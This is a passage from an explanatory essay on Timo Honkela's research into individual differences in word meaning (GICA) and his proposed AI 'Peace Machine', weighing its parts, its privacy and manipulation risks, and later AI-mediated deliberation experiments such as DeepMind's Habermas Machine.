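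The second case study used the State of the Union addresses, in which US presidents report to Congress. The presidents were the subjects, "health" was the concept, and the surrounding text provided the contexts. The analysis needed no questionnaire, so the researchers could include people they could not have surveyed. But with only one concept, the three-way tensor reduces to a table of presidents by contexts. Researchers can use it to compare how presidents used "health", but not to find a president who used another word for the same idea.

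The researchers applied multidimensional scaling, the SOM and NeRV across the two studies. They showed that the same framework could handle both answers to questions and existing texts, and could display individual differences that an average would hide. They suggested using GICA in areas such as conflict resolution, public planning and company mergers, but its usefulness there would depend on whether seeing the results helps participants understand each other better, which the studies did not test.

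### From differences in usage to differences in meaning

There is good evidence that people's concepts differ. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites research since the 1970s in which people differed markedly in how they defined a concept and in what they counted as an example of it. It describes this variation as neglected and proposes a new way to measure it, so researchers are still working on the problem that GICA addressed. It is less certain whether a particular difference in ratings or word counts reflects a difference in meaning.

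Presidents' speeches are a difficult case because presidents have different things to discuss. A president trying to pass an insurance law will use "health" near words about insurance and costs, while one facing an epidemic will use it near words about disease, even if both understand the word in the same way. Speechwriters also influence the wording. Word counts can therefore show what a president associated with health in public, but they are weak evidence of what that president privately meant.

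The survey has a similar problem with moral words. Anna and Ben might both define "fair" as giving people what they deserve, but disagree about what people deserve. Their ratings would then reflect a moral disagreement. Explaining what they each mean could still help them discover the disagreement before signing the deal, but it would not remove the conflict. GICA's ratings alone are not enough to tell a moral disagreement from a difference in meaning, so someone would have to ask Anna and Ben why they answered as they did.

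The contexts can be ambiguous too. "Reward for effort" could mean paying for hours worked or for results. If Anna and Ben read it differently, they may give the same rating but hold different views. For some words, researchers can avoid this by using physical measurements as the contexts. Honkela and Klaus Förger did so in 2013, using motion tracking to study the meanings of action verbs, but no comparable measurement exists for "fair".

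People also use rating scales differently. Suppose Cara rates "fair" as (4, 2). She may hold a milder version of Anna's view, or she may avoid the ends of scales. Subtracting each person's average turns Anna's ratings into (2, −2) and Cara's into (1, −1), which have the same pattern but different strengths. The distance measure then determines whether the two look identical or only similar.

Research on other surveys suggests that large contrasts are safer to interpret than small ones. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) repeated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers without assuming that all steps on a rating scale are equal. The direction of the results usually stayed the same, but their relative sizes often changed. If the same is true of GICA, the opposition between Anna and Ben would probably remain, but a claim that Anna is slightly closer to Cara than to someone else might not hold.

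A person's answers can also change from day to day. According to *Alignment Games* (2026), people include more things in a category when they are in a good mood, and their judgments also depend on the situation and their expertise. To check for such changes, a researcher could ask the same people again some weeks later. If Anna's two sets of answers differ from each other as much as they differ from Ben's, one survey is not enough to conclude that Anna and Ben use the word differently.

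Chance patterns are more likely when few people are surveyed. The example has only 20 people, fewer than the 50 ratings each one gave. Multidimensional scaling and the SOM produce a layout even from random answers, and a viewer may see groups in it. One check is to shuffle each column of ratings among the people many times and see whether the real data form clearer groups than the shuffled data. Even groups that pass this check may be specific to the people surveyed.

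Collecting more data is demanding, because each person has to rate every concept in every context. Ten concepts and 20 contexts require 200 ratings per person, or almost 17 minutes at five seconds each. Work by Tommi Vatanen, Honkela, Lagus and others in 2012 on handling missing values in SOMs might help, since each person could then answer only some of the questions. Analyzing people's writing instead would avoid the questionnaire, but few people have written enough about fairness for a program to estimate how they use the word.

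To test whether GICA improves understanding, researchers could randomly assign pairs of people with a shared problem either to see their GICA results or to talk for the same amount of time without them. Each person would then predict how the other would judge several new cases. If the pairs who saw the results predicted better, that would be direct evidence of improved understanding. Talking is the comparison because a simple question such as "What do you mean by fair?" might work just as well.

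## Digital humanities and the Peace Machine, 2014–2020

In 2014 Honkela moved from a technical university to the humanities. Until 2018 he held a fixed-term professorship of research into digital materials, shared by the University of Helsinki and the National Library of Finland. As the title suggests, the work concerned what scholars can do with books, newspapers and other sources in digital form. In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* (2020), an essay on how academic fields differ, Honkela recalled that one of his graduate students saw the word "Arts" in the faculty's English name and thought he had found a job in the fine arts.

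### Text mining for the humanities

Honkela's *The Importance of the Humanities* recounts his inaugural lecture, in which he said that people could fly to the moon and manufacture paper, but that the great unanswered questions belonged to the humanities and social sciences. According to his *Working on the Mystery of Knowledge*, he and his colleagues had already used machine learning to analyse texts including Shakespeare's sonnets, interviews and historical newspaper articles, as well as the fairy tales and presidential speeches. His long-term aim was a theory of meaning that treats differences between people and situations as facts to investigate.

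Honkela's new job included teaching. In September 2016 he, Pirjo Hiidenmaa and Maija Paavolainen organised *Kynä ja kone* ("Pen and machine"), an event on digital methods at the university's city-centre campus. In his slides for the event, Honkela contrasted two uses of statistics. A scholar can test a hypothesis on data, or can let a program build a model from the data. As an example of the second, he gave a map of Finnish science that he and Klami made in 2008 from documents of the Academy of Finland, a public research funder. One program picked out the characteristic terms, and a SOM then arranged the documents, with areas for chemistry, health sciences, and culture and society. He suggested that libraries could use automatic subject headings and programs that place a document in several classes to different degrees. He also remarked that researchers had invented many good methods decades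 earlier, when computers were too small to run them, and that others were now "reinventing" them.

On the last slide before the thanks, Honkela drew on his own research. Scholars who combine the results of many studies usually assume that the studies use words in the same way. Honkela proposed adding a model of how the meanings vary. For example, if one study finds that wellbeing rises with income and another finds that it doesn't, the results may not conflict, because the first study may have asked about comfort and the second about friendship and rest.

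He took this further in the 2020 essay, arguing that testing a hypothesis statistically doesn't help much if the people answering understand its words differently, as when they are asked whether something is just. Honkela thought researchers could study subjective meanings exactly, so he did not conclude that every interpretation was equally good. But he had never championed reliance on measurement, which he thought could not capture the variety of reality on its own. These views are hard to combine in practice, since GICA turns that variety into a table of numbers.

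By this time he was applying the same methods to social problems. *Network of Collaboration*, from the Helsinki Centre for Digital Humanities (HELDIG), describes his research on "socio-cognitive systems", which began with the hypothesis that AI can help with inequality, violence, climate change and communication between cultures. He divided the work into interventions whose effects researchers could study scientifically. The Peace Machine was a much larger proposal of the same kind.

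### How the book came about

Honkela learned in 2014 that he had an incurable brain tumour, and he said this was why he wrote the book while he still could. The University of Helsinki's *A learning machine as a messenger of peace* reported on the crowdfunding campaign a week and a half after it began. One of the campaign's supporters, a research professor at the National Consumer Research Centre, was pleasantly surprised by the contributions and compared Honkela to Socrates for enjoying strange questions.

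In April 2017, Honkela presented part of the idea to people who work on peace processes. He gave a keynote on a "dialogue of a million people" at the Third Conference on National Dialogues, held in Helsinki on 5 and 6 April, according to *Third Conference on National Dialogues* by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. National dialogues are broad talks about a country's political future, often held during or after a conflict.

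Gaudeamus published the 285-page *Rauhankone* the same year, with a subtitle that means "An AI researcher's testament". It includes a chapter by the American engineer Donald Wunsch, *How Can a Machine Promote Peace?* (2017). Pekka Haavisto, a Finnish politician who later became foreign minister, wrote a note to readers, which appears on *The Peace Machine*, a page by Ahlback Agency, which handles the book's foreign rights. He imagined the machine advising the UN Security Council, but also helping with everyday quarrels as a phone app.

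Much of the praise concerned Honkela's purpose and life story. The newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* called the book exceptional partly because it was so personal, and the publisher of Éditions Saint-Simon, which bought the French rights, praised the autobiographical approach. A blog review, *Merry Christmas, cyborgs* (2017), focused more on the proposal and called the basic idea simple "in principle". The Estonian publisher Koolibri also bought rights, and the agency offers publishers an English manuscript.

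Honkela presented the Peace Machine in Tokyo in June 2018. According to the Finnish Institute in Japan's *Professor Timo Honkela presented the Peace Machine Concept in a 2-day seminar*, he held a discussion with Shugo Nakamura of Toyo University at the Finnish embassy on 19 June and lectured on the book at the university the next day.

### Learning what each person means

Honkela thought the machine could have five to seven parts. The one closest to his research would gradually learn from a person's speech and writing what they mean by particular words. It could then compare what different people mean by the same word. If two parties were about to sign an agreement that promised "fair" treatment, it could warn them that they understood "fair" differently.

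The comparison comes from the 1993 speaker maps and from GICA, but the supply of data is new. A GICA survey covers a few chosen words on one occasion, while the Peace Machine would follow a person for years, easing GICA's shortage of data on each person. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, and says "fair" once in every 20,000, uses it about 290 times a year. That might be enough for a rough average, but if the uses are spread evenly over ten kinds of situation, each has only about 29. Even with more data, the machine would have to ask people why they use a word as they do.

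In the 2020 essay, Honkela called the study of individual interpretations "meaning negotiation", a term he had used in 2006 for simulated agents settling on names for colours. He described it as a central part of the Peace Machine, alongside emotions and society, and thought it had become more feasible as more language data became available.

### Modelling emotions

People can understand each other's words and still quarrel because one of them is angry. Honkela therefore wanted the machine to model emotions, and the blog review mentions digital assistants that would help people communicate and control their anger. Such an assistant might detect that a message is much harsher than its writer's usual style and suggest waiting an hour before sending it. It would have to learn each writer's style, because the same phrase may be furious from one person and playful from another.

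This idea of a personal baseline fits Honkela's earlier work, but the emotional part was mostly new, since his word maps and GICA did not model feelings. A program that recognises anger may not be able to calm it, and a badly timed suggestion to calm down could make things worse.

### Looking for settlements that suit several parties

Honkela also wanted the machine to find "win-win" solutions using multi-objective optimisation, a branch of mathematics for problems with several goals that may conflict. The technique was well established but outside his main line of research, since a SOM arranges data and does not choose between settlements.

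Suppose two villages dispute the water and the fishing rights of a river. Village A values all the water at 8 points and all the fishing at 2. Village B values the water at 4 and the fishing at 6. If a village gets half of either, it gets half the points.

| Settlement | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each to each village | 5 | 5 |
| All water to A, all fishing to B | 8 | 6 |
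| Five-sixths of the water to A, the rest of the water and all fishing to B | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Everything to A | 10 | 0 |

The usual test is whether another settlement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Splitting everything in half fails this test, because both villages do better in the second and third rows. A program can find such improvements when the sides care about different things, and negotiators may miss them if each side hides its priorities.

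All three of the other settlements pass the test, including the one that gives everything to A. The mathematics can rule out wasteful settlements, but people still have to choose among those that remain. The second row gives the larger total and the third gives equal results, so the villages could argue about which is fairer. The program also depends on honest answers, because A may get a better deal by pretending to care more about fishing than it does.

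### A conversation among millions

The fourth part was large-scale discussion. According to the blog review, Honkela proposed consulting millions or even hundreds of millions of people directly and having computers analyse the "minutes". Listening to a million people speak for one minute each would take 694 days without a break. Machine translation would let people take part in their own languages, although Honkela wanted computers to go beyond the plain information that translation systems handled.

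His earlier research supports the sorting, since the WEBSOM team already had methods for mapping about a million documents. Running a dialogue is harder, because participants need to answer each other and see what happened to their contributions. A map might also place a small group's objection among many similar-sounding messages that support the proposal. Someone would have to check for this, especially in a peace process, where a small armed group can wreck a settlement that most people accept.

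### A hundred years

Wunsch called the Peace Machine "the most likely outcome" in an endorsement that appears in Ahlback Agency's *French rights sold to The Peace Machine by Timo Honkela*. Honkela said that the technology for most of the parts basically existed, but he expected the whole to take "one hundred years or so". The remaining problems were putting the machine into practice and persuading people to accept it.

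He also did not want a program to work out right and wrong by watching what people do. In the 2020 essay he wrote that machine learning could not straightforwardly derive laws or moral principles from human behaviour. For example, bribery isn't right just because most people in a country take bribes. He thought traditional rule-based AI was not enough either, because the relation between rules and the world is too complicated. He had reached a similar conclusion from the Finnish database program of the 1980s, but he now gave rules a more positive role, as principles that people had agreed on. He hoped the Peace Machine would help bring the world closer to realising the UN's declaration of human rights.

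His fullest public statement on who should control AI came in a dispute with the physicist Kari Enqvist, who had written a column about AI for the Finnish broadcaster Yle. In *Luonnontieteellinen ja humanistinen näkökulma tekoälytutkimukseen* (2018), Honkela called the column narrow. Enqvist had ended by wishing that people knew how to prepare for the coming change, and Honkela replied that political and business leaders should ask sociologists, historians, linguists and others who study people. He wrote that even a machine that neither feels nor understands could do more and more jobs better than people. The issue for now, he argued, was what the people who control the machines do with them and how wisely society regulates the development, rather than machines seizing power. He ended by apologising to Enqvist for any offence and saying that people should not compete and quarrel, even if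 issues may.

### Conflicts of interest

The Peace Machine's main weakness as a peace plan is that many enemies already understand each other well. Two states that claim the same port may agree about what "port" and "ours" mean. Honkela's answer was to search for settlements that serve several parties, which works when there is more than one thing to trade, as with the villages. If the villages disputed only the water, every gain for A would be a loss for B.

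Honkela thought people overestimated how often that happens. Enqvist had argued that the economy could now grow only through efficiency, because the physical world no longer changes in essential ways. Honkela replied that physical limits and zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, had little relevance to a digital economy built on attention. His example was the money that people had created around football. This is a fair point about wealth, but it is less useful for disputes over a holy site or a border, and it doesn't help with a leader who stays in power because a war continues.

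Clearer meanings can make an agreement harder to reach. UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not say "the territories", and diplomats have argued ever since over whether Israel must withdraw from all of them. If a machine had required the parties to settle the question, the resolution might not have passed. Honkela's machine could instead warn the parties about the ambiguity and leave the wording to them. They might still choose the vague phrase, but they would know they were postponing a dispute.

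### Intimate surveillance

A program that learns what someone means by "fair" from everything they say will also learn about their illnesses, debts and affairs. Honkela acknowledged that the loss of privacy was a disadvantage, but said the right incentives could solve the problem, since people already let social media companies analyse them.

That answer is weak because it gives a reason to expect that people would accept the machine, but no reason to think they would be right to. Someone who talks to a user has not agreed to anything, yet the machine would pick up both sides of the conversation. In a war, a record of private speech could get people killed.

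A safer design could keep each person's data on their own phone and share only a warning that two people differ over a word. This would reduce the danger but not remove it. If Ben learns from the warning that Anna means "equal shares" by "fair", he also learns something about her politics.

People who know that a machine is always listening may quarrel less because they are afraid to speak. *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, uses Johan Galtung's term "negative peace" for the absence of war or open violence, and argues that lasting peace also depends on good relationships, dignity and freedom. Honkela wanted mutual understanding, so fewer quarrels would not be enough to show that his machine had worked.

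### Whoever runs the machine

The knowledge that helps people understand each other can also help someone deceive them. Suppose a politician knows that Anna and Ben mean different things by "fair" and promises both of them a fair tax. Each hears what they want, and the politician has deliberately created a false agreement. With a model of every voter, a campaign could do this for each word in its programme.

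Honkela answered this danger best in his reply to Enqvist, where he placed the responsibility on the people in charge and called for regulation. According to the agency's page, he also believed that AI has good uses but that societies must choose them. He was right about where the danger lies, but his answer does not settle whom a country at war should trust with the machine. A government is often one of the parties, and a foreign company may have its own interests. One possible safeguard is to give every participant the same text and show them all how the program produced it, which would make it harder to tell each person a different story.

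### Later projects and experiments

Peacemakers have since tried parts of the same programme, mainly the large discussions, though the similarity doesn't show that they got the idea from Honkela. The fourth National Dialogues conference in Helsinki was about technology in peacebuilding and its risks, according to *Top experts gather to an international conference in Helsinki*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. United Nations University's *Robots will not only wage future wars but also future peace* proposed digital focus groups in which thousands of people could respond to a draft peace deal in real time. In 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen used Remesh, a commercial discussion tool, to collect views on a ceasefire and the peace process. The UN mission in Libya held similar dialogues in 2020 and 2021, in which participants called for an end to foreign intervention.

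The participants in Yemen were anonymous. A Finnish peace expert quoted in thisisFINLAND's *Constructive conversation* gives anonymity as a reason for using such platforms, because it helps to even out differences in power between participants. Anonymity also protects them, but it rules out the part of the Peace Machine that learns over many years what each person means, so organisers may have to choose between anonymity and this long-term learning.

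A more direct test of AI as a mediator came from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain discussed political questions through it, in these steps:

1. Each person writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground.
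3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program combines the predicted rankings to choose one.
4. The participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the AI's as clearer and less biased. After the discussion, participants had often moved towards a shared position. The team replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

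A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The participants were also discussing policy in a country at peace and had little to lose by compromising. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a program can turn individual opinions into a text that a divided group will accept, and it did not involve monitoring anyone's private life.

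It is weaker evidence that the participants understood each other. They could all endorse a statement calling for "fair" taxes while expecting different taxes. The experiment measured support for the statements and changes in people's positions, so it could not rule out that some of the new agreement was false agreement in Honkela's sense.
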